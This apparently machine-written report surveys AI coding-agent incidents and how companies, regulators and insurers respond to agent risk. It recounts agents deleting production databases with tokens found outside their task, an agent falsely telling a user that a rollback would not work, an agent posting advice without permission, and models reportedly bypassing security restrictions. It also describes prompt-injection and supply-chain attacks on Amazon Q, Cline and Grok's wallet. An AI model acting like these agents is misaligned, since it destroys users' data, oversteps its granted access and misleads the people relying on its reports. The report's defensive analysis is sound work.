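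The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data manually (Fortune, 2025), but a less persistent user might have given up. SaaStr later explained that the agent could not guide users through recovery because it had no access to Replit's internal backup documentation.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, treated the deletion as a flaw in the product. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he called it "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and a post-mortem. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones automatically, which Masad said would prevent such deletions "categorically", according to The Stack. The company also improved its rollback system and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

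PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database nine months later. On 24 April 2026, the company was using Cursor's coding agent with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database and the hosting company, Railway, give this sequence:

1. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch between credentials.
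2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway.
3. It searched the code and found a Railway access token in a file unrelated to its task. The token gave access to everything in the PocketOS account.
4. It sent a single deletion request, and Railway deleted the production volume immediately.

The founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the volume's backups were gone too. Railway's account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that the request also triggered a deletion of the backups, which made them look unavailable to the customer. Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and it recovered all the data.

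Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the same deletion in case they had made it by mistake, but deletions requested through its API took effect immediately because automated scripts relied on that behaviour. Abdelwahab also concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required.

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database that it had mistaken for a test one, according to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"). A developer had given the model unrestricted access. Backups restored only part of the data.

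### Amazon's dispute over Kiro

*Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error'*, a Financial Times report from February 2026, described an outage at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. Four unnamed people told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes in mid-December. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system used by customers was down for 13 hours.

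Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption had affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, changes by Kiro normally need approval from two people, but the agent had its operator's permissions.

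The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, but argued that the same misconfigured role could have caused the same problem with any tool or by hand. That is true, and it means the role was dangerous for anyone to hold, but a person might not have chosen to delete a working system. Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, according to The Decoder. Outsiders cannot check this without error rates for engineers and agents doing the same work.

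Both sides have an interest in the outcome. GeekWire pointed out that Amazon sells these tools to its cloud customers, so a story about outages caused by AI is especially unwelcome. Some of the Amazon employees in the Financial Times report doubted the company's push to adopt coding assistants. The sides also disagree about a second outage. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", but it had earlier told reporters that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Amazon may be denying that the incident affected AWS, not that it happened.

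ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes a Meta employee who used an agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer without permission. An employee followed the advice, and for more than two hours engineers could see company data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest internal severity rating. A permission prompt on the final step might not have helped, since the employee who took that step believed the advice was sound.

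### Attacks through Amazon Q, Cline and Grok

In the Amazon Q case, Amazon delivered an attacker's instructions to users in an update to its Q Developer extension, which adds Amazon's coding agent to the VS Code editor. AWS (2025) found that a GitHub token in the extension's build system had too many permissions. The attacker used the token to add code to the public project, and Amazon's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. The added instructions were meant to make the agent delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025).

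The code contained a syntax error, so it never called the agent on the machines of users who had installed the update. AWS said that the attack had affected no customer resources. BeyondMachines reported that the attacker told the news site 404 Media they wanted to expose Amazon's "AI security theater", so the error may have been deliberate. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released a clean version.

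Cline, another coding tool, used an agent built on Claude to sort issues on its GitHub project. Any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands and edit files, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. An attacker could therefore take over the agent with a malicious issue title. Researcher Adnan Khan tried to warn Cline but got no answer. He published the flaw on 9 February 2026, and Cline's maintainers removed the vulnerable workflow about 30 minutes later, according to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*.

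But they left a publishing token valid. On 17 February, an unknown attacker used it to release version 2.3.0 on npm, the registry developers use to install JavaScript software. The release also installed OpenClaw, a separate open-source AI agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the attacker reportedly got the publishing credentials by hijacking the agent and then tampering with stored files that GitHub's automated jobs share. The timeline shows that the attacker had opened test issues by 31 January, so Khan's article probably did not give them the idea.

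The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours. Developers downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in that period, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) stresses that the rest of the package was identical to the previous release and that the attacker delivered no malicious code. This limited the damage, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish something much worse. Cline revoked the token and switched to a publishing method that verifies the identity of GitHub's automated job.

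Of the six incidents, the theft from Grok's wallet caused the clearest financial loss. Bankr, a service that makes cryptocurrency transactions in response to written commands, had automatically created a wallet for Grok, xAI's chatbot. On 4 May 2026, an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok reportedly translated it into English in a public reply that tagged Bankr's bot. The bot treated the reply as a command and sent 3 billion DRB tokens out of the wallet.

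According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker had first given the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked the bot's transfer tools. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that Grok's X account controlled it entirely. CryptoSlate could not review the attacker's original message for *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* because the message had disappeared.

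Grok only wrote text, and a test of Grok alone might have counted its translation as harmless and correct. The loss occurred because Bankr treated that text as authorization to spend money.

### What changed and what stayed acceptable

The last column of this table is an inference from the changes that each company announced.

| Company | What was possible before | What changed | What remains possible |
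|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | The agent could delete live data while developing | Separate databases, better rollback, a planning-only mode | Damage to development work, or false reports about it |
| Railway | A request could delete a volume and its backups at once | 48 hours to undo both | Misuse of a broad token for anything that cannot be undone |
| Amazon (Kiro) | An agent with an engineer's role could change production without a second person's approval | Mandatory peer review for production access | A harmful change that the reviewer also approves |
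| Amazon (Q Developer) | An over-broad token could add code to a release | New credentials | Harmful commands that arrive by another route |
| Cline | A stranger's issue could start an agent with broad powers | No such workflow, and a different publishing method | An unauthorised release through a compromised publishing job |

Few of these companies had visibly made an informed decision to accept the risk before the incident. Railway came closest, since it had deliberately kept immediate deletion for automated requests, but it may not have considered agents when it did so. Masad said the deletion should never have been possible, which suggests that Replit had not chosen to allow it. Khan had warned Cline about the risk and received no answer, but nothing shows that anyone at Cline weighed the risk and decided to accept it. Most of these risks were closer to "not mentioned" than to "accepted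 in writing" before the incidents.

Explaining Railway's position publicly, Abdelwahab writes that an agent's interpretation of a task can drift and that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake. His remedy is to make destructive actions slow and recovery fast. Railway has therefore reduced the consequences of agents' errors and accepted that errors will continue.

The 48-hour window, which Railway (2026) announced on 1 May, does not help with data that an agent has already sent to a stranger. Railway has also kept the account-wide tokens, although it has promised to make their scope clearer when users create them. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server instead. Its fixed set of tools prevents an agent from inventing new actions, but the agent can still use a permitted action on the wrong project, so Abdelwahab's claim that the tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue"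 is too strong.

Amazon's changes are harder to assess. The Stack noted that the company had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the new review rule covers access by agents. New credentials closed the route into the Q Developer release but did not change what the agent could do on a user's computer. AWS acknowledged in an October bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), that both tools could run certain commands on a malicious file without human confirmation. The bulletin responded to Johann Rehberger's published research, not to the July attack.

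### Where reports of accidents go

The attack on Amazon Q has a CVE record, although it destroyed nothing. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) lists it with a medium severity score of 5.1 and recommends removing version 1.84.0. The unauthorised release of Cline has a public advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script*. Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion and Amazon's account of the Kiro outage mention no CVE record.

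The PocketOS deletion would fit badly into a CVE record because Railway's interface carried out a properly authenticated request, as designed, and Railway's customers had no new version to install. Amazon attributes its incident to one misconfigured role. Replit's deletion looks more like a product flaw, but Replit runs the service and could change it for all its customers.

Bug bounties are also poorly suited to reporting such incidents. Crane had no attacker to report and no result that staff could reproduce. He would also have had to choose among Cursor, Anthropic and Railway, since each company's product contributed to the incident. Of the programmes described earlier, OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty is the most likely to accept a similar report about OpenAI's own products.

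Lemkin and Crane both complained on X. Masad replied to Lemkin there, and Railway changed its interface within about a week of Crane's loss. Railway invites other customers to use its support forum, Central Station, or to contact its staff on social media. In the forum thread *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, the customer johanstivenrengifo reported asking Railway's built-in agent to analyse a connection error. According to the customer, the agent deleted the database and a disk holding about 400 MB of production backups, then set up an empty replacement. The thread has no replies, and the customer marked it as solved. Railway may have helped privately, but the thread doesn't show whether the customer recovered the data.

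This report also seems to conflict with Railway's assurance that its agent submits all destructive operations for the user's review. The customer may have approved the deletion without understanding it, the safeguard may have failed, or Railway may have added the safeguard after the deletion.

Large companies review such accidents internally. Amazon uses a process called Correction of Error for incidents, whether or not customers noticed them, and Meta's severity rating came from a similar system. The company's engineers can learn from these reviews, but customers who use the same agent normally find out about an incident only if the company publishes its findings or somebody leaks them.

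### What incident collections can and cannot show

The AI Incident Database lists some of these accidents, with PocketOS as incident 1469, the Grok theft as 1556 and the Cline attack as 1680. The database covers all kinds of AI, including incidents of stereotypes in generated images and climate misinformation on YouTube, so these numbers are not a count of agent failures. The Cline attack happened nearly three months before the Grok theft but has a higher number, so the editors probably added it late. Any count for recent months may therefore rise.

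Two of the database's rules lower its incident count. An incident must have been reported elsewhere before it can be added, so accidents that companies keep secret are left out. The database also groups "variants", cases with the same causes, harms and AI system, under the first one reported. The count might not change if ten more companies lost data to the same agent in the same way.

The OECD runs a monitor that labels an event an incident if harm has occurred, or a hazard if harm could plausibly occur. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) treats the stolen tokens as actual harm to property. Headlines can blur the distinction, as in OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), which sounds like a real attack on developers' machines but describes a demonstration by researchers at 0DIN.

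AI also writes the monitor's summaries, and some contain mistakes. OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes", but even the Financial Times reported that engineers had allowed it to make changes. OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) refers to "Meta's OpenClaw", but OpenClaw, which the Cline attacker installed, is an independent open-source project.

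Journalists' choices affect what both collections contain. An AI agent destroying months of work makes a good story, which can spread before anyone has established the cause. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to a server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) presented the claim as disputed. A day later, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* put the claim in its headline and the denial from the broadcaster, TV4, further down. Priestley's *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026) reports that TV4 had investigated and blamed human error and a failed backup, with no AI involved.

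The incident collections are likely to omit many ordinary losses and to include some events that did not happen as described. Lemkin and Crane could attract attention online, but the customer on Railway's forum, who had also lost a database, got no press coverage.

Incident totals depend heavily on what the compilers count. Kumar and colleagues found 92 safety failures with no attacker in their registry of agent incidents. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counted 188 cases of damage without an attacker. Cyera sells protection against such damage, which could have influenced its count, but different definitions and search methods could also explain the gap.

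These collections are good evidence that a type of failure happens in practice. In all three of the main accidents, for example, the agent had access to production systems that it didn't need for its task or that nobody had meant to give it. But the collections can't be used to estimate how likely a failure is, because nobody publishes a count of the tasks agents carry out. If reported accidents doubled in a year while the number of tasks tripled, the rate per task would have fallen by a third.

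## What organisations that adopt agents restrict and accept

Organisations that use agents mostly limit what the agents can reach and how much they do before a person steps in. In a 2025 survey, about two thirds of deployed agents ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened. Under government guidance, organisations should set stricter limits than many now apply and make clear who is responsible for the remaining risk. Some insurers are excluding losses that involve generative AI, so adopters may have to bear losses they expected a policy to cover. Vendors and customers can each make a good case that the other should do more to prevent those losses.

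### How long agents run before a person intervenes

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and surveyed 306 people who build them. Of the 86 respondents who described systems in production or pilot use, 60 answered a question about autonomy. Among those 60, 68% reported that their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% reported fewer than five.

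Sixteen of the 20 teams also fix the order of the agent's steps. For example, one agent helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and then identifies risks. The agent decides how to do each step but can't change the overall goal. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and it does so in a sandbox with automated tests.

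The teams said they limit steps because the problem is complex, the agent's plans are unpredictable and long runs take time. Security is not the main reason for these limits. A step limit also doesn't cap the damage an agent can do, since the agent at PocketOS deleted a production database with a single request.

The 68% figure comes from only 60 answers, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. The researchers found many respondents through their own networks and events. They collected the data between April and November 2025, before the current generation of models, and they advise against reading the results as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. Several AI vendors, including Amazon, Google and IBM, supported the research with gifts.

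Vendors' own surveys are weaker evidence. Pan and colleagues cite one by LangChain, which makes software for building agents. Its sample of 1,300 respondents is far larger, but LangChain benefits if agents look popular and manageable, and people who answer a vendor's survey are more likely to be its customers.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has a similar conflict of interest, but it relies on records of what people did. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls (individual actions) by agents that its customers had built on Claude. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard and 73% from agents with some human involvement. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

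At that last rate, an agent that makes 500 tool calls a day would do something irreversible about four times a day. The three percentages alone don't show whether a person approved those actions. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not inspect the underlying data because of its privacy rules. Some of the calls were probably simulations. Agents that make many small edits also count for more in the sample than agents that finish in a few actions.

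Anthropic found that humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step of a long task is impractical, but mistakes in such a task may be harder to notice afterwards.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when needed.

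Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support that reading. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). These interruptions show that users were paying attention, but not that they would have noticed a dangerous command before it ran. Claude Code also still asked for approval by default at the time, so users had chosen this independence themselves.

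### Limits on access, actions and products

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed make up for unreliable agents mainly by restricting the systems around them. The right-hand column of this table is inferred from how each restriction works.

| Restriction | Example from the interviews | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | An agent investigates faults and writes bug reports, and engineers decide what to change | A wrong diagnosis, or a leak of something the agent has read |
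| Sandbox and tests | Agents that can write code must pass rule-based checks before their changes reach the live system | A harmful change that passes the checks |
| Restricted interface | An agent uses a simplified set of functions that hides the details of the live system | Misuse of a permitted function |
| The user's permissions | An agent has the same access rights as the person it works for | Anything that person could damage |
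| Human approval | Agents that serve outside customers need approval at critical steps | Approval by someone who hasn't checked the action |

Many organisations also give agents to their own staff first. In the survey, 52% of deployed agents were used mainly by employees and 40% mainly by outside customers. Interviewees said that mistakes inside the company do less harm and that an expert is usually nearby to catch them.

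The interviewed teams put quality and correctness ahead of security, and often relied on restrictions such as read-only access for security as well. These restrictions work better against mistakes than against attackers. A read-only agent can't delete a database, but if it reads text from strangers and can send messages, an attacker may still get it to leak what it reads. In the survey, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data.

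NIST's *Back to the Future*, written by two of the agency's staff and published in August 2026, reports that people commonly give agents their own personal and work logins. It draws on public comments and talks with the industry and gives no count. An agent with an employee's login can do everything the employee can, and the logs record its actions under the employee's name. Amazon's Kiro, for example, had its operator's broad permissions.

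Long-lived access keys cause similar trouble. They are often the fastest way to get an agent working, but anyone who finds one can use it. NIST warns that they often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs, and the agent at PocketOS found the key it used in a file unrelated to its task. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identity, linked to the person or system that operates it, and short-lived credentials that work only for a narrow purpose.

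Some organisations ban certain software. A few of the interviewed teams built their own agent software because company security policy prohibited some outside libraries. *Meta and Microsoft want to stop their employees using Claude* (Hale, 2026) describes a ban motivated instead by the two companies' wish to rely less on other firms' AI. Both companies also develop their own AI, so their decision is poor evidence that they consider Claude unsafe.

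US banks are tightening their limits on AI agents after experimental OpenAI models bypassed security restrictions and got into systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to International Business Times' *US Banks Tighten Controls On AI Agents. Emergency 'Kill Switches' Under Review* (2026).

Constantin (2026), in *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*, interviewed Mick McNeil, who runs a London startup that sells banks software for controlling agents. The software lets an administrator choose each agent's tools and data, and important steps can require a named person's approval. Authorised staff can stop one run, one agent or all agents at once, and the software records every stop in a log designed to reveal tampering. If a safety check is down, the software blocks the request.

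McNeil said that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". This is a notable admission from someone who sells protection, but it also helps to sell the product's other controls. He would not discuss what had triggered an approval or a stop at any customer, so there is no public evidence of how well these controls work in practice.

### Who owns the remaining risk

An organisation that accepts the risk of using an agent accepts everything its safeguards may miss for as long as it uses the agent. A person who approves one of the agent's payments accepts much less, because the approval doesn't cover any bad payment the agent may make later.

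In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies ask organisations to define in their policies who owns an agent's risk and who is legally accountable for it. They add in their pre-deployment checklist that a system should include only components whose risks the owner "fully understands and accepts". They don't specify which job the owner should hold.

Quinn and colleagues published a sample risk register that gives a format for the record. The following is an invented entry for a company whose agent pays suppliers' invoices.

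| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Risk | Hidden text in an invoice makes the agent pay an attacker |
| Rating after safeguards | Likelihood 0.2, impact 0.3, exposure 6% |
| Safeguards | The agent has its own login, and a person approves any payment above £200 |
| Accepted loss | Up to 25 unapproved payments a day, or £5,000 |
| Owner | The finance director |
| Review | Every six months, and whenever the vendor changes the model or its default settings |

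The finance director is a better owner of the risk than the developer who set up the agent, because the finance department would bear the loss and can judge whether the time saved is worth the risk. The entry also depends on how quickly someone would notice a fraud. If staff check payments only once a week, the company could lose £25,000 over five working days before anyone intervened.

Reviews matter because the agent and its surroundings change. The six agencies describe an invented company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every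 action.

Vendors can also change an agent without the customer choosing the change. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before making the same change to their accounts. A company that accepted the risk of using Claude with manual approval should reconsider that decision when the email arrives.

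Responsibility is harder to assign when several agents work together. If one agent retrieves a record, another plans a payment and a third sends it, the logs may not show which one caused an error. An owner named in advance would be answerable for any loss, even if nobody could trace the cause.

### What government guidance asks of deployers

The six agencies' guidance, published in May 2026, is the most detailed official advice on using agents. Apart from limiting agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, its main requests to organisations that run agents are:

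- A person should approve actions where a mistake would be costly, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.
- The software should hold any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.
- The organisation, and not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.
- Each agent should have its own identity and only the access that its current task requires.
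- Agents should begin with little access and gain more as the organisation learns how they behave.
- Limits on resources should interrupt tasks that run too long. They also help against attacks that try to exhaust an organisation's computing power.

Many deployments don't follow this advice. Most of the agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues handled confidential data, which conflicts with the rule about non-sensitive tasks. Claude Code's default settings let a classifier approve commands that use the network, so an organisation that took the advice on outgoing data literally would have to change those settings.

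The agencies also want organisations to put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency, but 80% of the surveyed developers with deployed agents gave higher productivity as a reason for building them. A company that followed the guidance strictly would lose some of the productivity gain it wanted. The guidance is advisory, so companies can decide how much of that gain to give up.

NIST is more cautious about human approval and warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests start clicking "allow" to keep the work moving. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending login requests to someone's phone until the person approves one. The two positions are compatible if organisations require approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm. The six agencies suggest this approach when they ask organisations to sort actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

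The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated much of this advice for individuals in August, after an agent took an unapproved action it couldn't reverse.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) covers what to do when an agent exceeds its limits without an attacker's involvement. The three US agencies published these ten voluntary practices in October, mainly for organisations that train and test advanced agents, but noted that the practices may also apply to deployers. The practices include monitoring for unexpected activity, shutting it down, keeping evidence and checking that the agent is contained before it resumes work. Organisations should then coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

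The recommended practices cover significant actions that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take. They would probably cover a deletion like the one at PocketOS, which bug bounties and CVE records handle badly. A deployer that followed them would report such an accident even though no flaw in ordinary software caused it.

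NIST has made less progress on detailed technical requirements, and companies do not yet have a complete official checklist for agents. In February 2026, NIST was still asking companies how they might identify agents on their networks and how agents differ from other software (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, 2026). NIST is also preparing "overlays", which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular kinds of system. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated in October 2026, lists overlays for single agents and for groups of agents only as proposals. (US agencies now write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", under an executive order of 29 September.)

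### Supervisors and insurers

The evidence so far suggests that responsibility falls mainly on the adopter, though financial supervisors could shift some of it to vendors. Constantin reported McNeil's view that a bank remains accountable when its agent fails. McNeil sells to banks and has an interest in that answer, but it is consistent with the six agencies' advice that organisations using agents should assign responsibility for errors.

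Constantin reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority has cautioned developers of agents that they might need to be authorised. Authorisation would bring some vendors under direct supervision, but it wouldn't necessarily relieve a bank of its own duties, because two firms can both answer to a regulator for the same service.

Insurance is changing faster. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording, introduced exclusions for generative AI. According to Carrier Management (2026), one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI from general liability policies. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in the article, has seen more insurers apply to state regulators to use the new wording.

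Insurers can choose whether to add the exclusions. Darryl Smith, a partner at the law firm Clyde & Co, told Insurance News that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely they do so. Until those results are public, the existence of the exclusions doesn't show how many adopters have lost cover.

The exclusions may matter less for agents than they appear to, because general liability insurance covers claims by others and would not normally pay to replace a company's own deleted database even without them. An exclusion could matter if an agent published a defamatory statement about a competitor, or sent a faulty command that injured a worker at another firm.

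Other policies are more relevant to the incidents described earlier. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) advises policyholders that cyber or property insurance may cover lost business when an AI system fails. Privacy claims may fall under cyber insurance or technology errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers faulty software and services. A company whose agent leaked customer records might therefore still be able to claim on its insurance.

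But many of these policies don't mention AI, so insurers and policyholders may dispute whether a loss is covered. According to the law firm Fenwick, insurers are moving to address AI explicitly, sometimes by promising cover but more often by excluding it. An adopter that has recorded its response to a risk as "transfer" should therefore check the policy wording at each renewal. If the insurer has added an exclusion, the adopter would bear the loss again, perhaps without having decided to.

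### Should the vendor or the customer carry the risk?

A vendor often can't see what its customer has built. Anthropic says it can't reliably group a business customer's requests into complete sessions, and that a person may review an agent's work at a stage Anthropic can't observe. The customer knows whether a database has backups, whether a mailbox contains medical records and whether a bank can reverse a payment. A command that is harmless in one company may be ruinous in another, so a vendor that blocked it everywhere would also stop customers who had prepared for it. On this view, choosing an agent's permissions resembles choosing a new employee's permissions, which is normally the employer's decision and not the software vendor's.

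Customers also usually don't know how often an agent makes mistakes on their kind of task, and they can't retrain the model. If a vendor fixes a flaw quietly, customers may not learn that they were exposed. A vendor can also improve a default once for everybody, whereas each customer has to find and understand the right setting. For example, Railway's 48-hour window for undoing deletions also protects users who have never thought about the problem.

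Other evidence also favours safe defaults. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had engineers and direct experience of agents, yet they gave security lower priority than correctness. A small business with no security staff is unlikely to do better. NIST reports broad agreement that, for consumers, the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", or people will keep sharing their passwords with agents.

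The two arguments largely concern different safeguards. Most customers need a sandbox, narrow credentials and a way to undo deletions, and the vendor of the agent or of the connected service can supply these by default. Only the customer can decide which mailbox to connect, which payments need approval and how much money it can afford to lose. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners divide the work similarly, with separate advice on design, development, deployment and operation. However, they address their advice on safe defaults to both vendors and operators, so it does not establish who is at fault when an unsafe default causes a loss.

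Under the terms of service described earlier, a customer can bear most of a loss that only the vendor could have prevented. Vendors still want to protect their reputations, and large customers can negotiate better contracts, but a small customer has little influence over the default or the terms.

Some of the risk also falls on businesses that never chose to use an agent. NIST points out that a shop may be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password. If the agent orders the wrong goods, the shop may have to pay for the return.

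## How the same companies treat flaws in ordinary software

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic judge flaws in agents much as they judge flaws in ordinary software, by what an attacker gains and how much the victim has to do. They also accept some risks in ordinary software. The main difference is that a programmer can fix an ordinary injection flaw completely, while a vendor that blocks one hidden instruction leaves the model open to others. Public records of agent flaws are incomplete, partly because the rules for issuing them suit flaws with a specific fix.

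The table sets each company's treatment of agents beside its treatment of ordinary flaws.

| | Microsoft | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a flaw | Effect on data or access, for both | Effect on data or accounts, for both | Some agent hijacks go to a separate safety programme | A bypassed permission prompt counts; the injection behind it may not |
| Severity | Harm and the victim's effort, for both | Impact and type of product, for both | Hijacks in the safety programme must work half the time | CVSS scores for both |
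| Payment | Less for prompt injection than for code injection | Similar for some similar effects | One scale for security flaws in ChatGPT and Codex | $100 and $4,800 in two agent cases |
| CVE record | Possible for both | Possible for both, but some agent flaws have none | Generally only for software that users install | Possible for both, but some agent flaws have none |
| Promise about timing | Priority for the top two ratings | A "sensible timeframe" | Aims to acknowledge reports within three business days | Repair "to the extent feasible" |

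OpenAI separates the two kinds of flaw most clearly. Its Safety Bug Bounty takes issues that do not meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. Two attacks that steal the same file could therefore go to different programmes.

### Severity of the same attack

Microsoft rates a Windows flaw Critical if an attacker can take over a computer during normal use without the victim seeing a warning or prompt. The rating drops to Important if a prompt appears or the victim has to take extensive action. Typing in a web address counts as extensive, but clicking a link in an email doesn't.

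For online services, Microsoft bases severity mainly on the data an attacker could reach. It rates an SQL injection, which inserts an attacker's commands into a database query, as Critical if the attacker gains higher privileges in another customer's part of the service and as Important if the attacker stays within the same customer's part.

| Attack | Windows | Online services | AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
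| Steals private data with no action by the victim | Important | Critical for the most confidential data | Critical |
| Takes control after the victim clicks a link | Critical | Important | Important |
| Injects text or commands but exposes nothing sensitive | No direct equivalent | Moderate | Below Important if it only changes the model's output |

"Takes control" means something different in each column. In Windows, the attacker runs code on the computer; in an online service, they steal the victim's login session; and in an AI product, they act with the victim's privileges.

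Microsoft rates flaws in AI more like flaws in online services than flaws in Windows. This suits an assistant like Copilot, which works with customers' data on Microsoft's servers, better than it suits an agent that runs commands on a laptop. If Microsoft classed a one-click hijack of such an agent as prompt injection, it would rate the attack lower than a one-click takeover of Windows, even if the attacker could do the same damage.

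Microsoft also gives prompts a lot of weight when it rates flaws in ordinary software. For a Windows flaw, it considers "just that a prompt of some form exists", not how clear the warning is or how likely users are to click through it. Reliance on prompts that people approve without reading is therefore older than agents. However, Microsoft still counts a Windows flaw behind a prompt as a flaw and can rate it Important, whereas Anthropic treats the result of a harmful command as the user's responsibility if the user approved it in Claude Code.

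Another Windows rule would be useful for agents. If an attacker can combine a flaw with intended behaviour to do something worse, Microsoft rates the flaw by the worse result. For example, Microsoft would rate a small bug as remote code execution if it let a stranger's text reach an agent that is meant to run commands. The rule wouldn't help with the calendar attack on Claude Desktop Extensions, because Anthropic regards every step of that attack as intended.

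### Accepted risks in Windows and Google's services

Microsoft accepts that an administrator of a Windows computer can control its kernel, the core of the operating system. It rates an unintended leak of kernel memory on a server as Important only if the program that reads the memory lacks administrator rights. Microsoft says memory corruption in administrator scenarios raises no security concerns "by definition", though it still counts as a reliability problem. An administrator can already replace most of the software on the machine, so an attacker with administrator rights gains little from these flaws.

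Anthropic reasons similarly about Claude Desktop Extensions, which users have given full access to their computers. But the Windows attacker must already be an administrator, while the calendar attacker only has to send an invitation and gets access through the agent. Microsoft also tells customers that a program with ordinary user rights can't become an administrator without proper authorisation, and may issue an advisory if that assurance fails.

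Google lists common reports that typically earn no reward under its main rules, and explains why it excludes many of them. The copy described here dates from February 2025.

- **Redirects.** Some Google links forward visitors to other websites, which can make a phishing link look trustworthy. Google considers the benefits of a few closely monitored redirectors greater than the risk.
- **Displaying other sites' content.** Google makes the same argument for products such as Google Translate, which show other sites' pages under a Google address.
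- **Forced logouts.** Because of the way browser cookies work, no website can fully prevent another site from logging its users out.
- **Forged email.** Google knows that people send forged messages to Gmail users and is working to make its filter deal with them.

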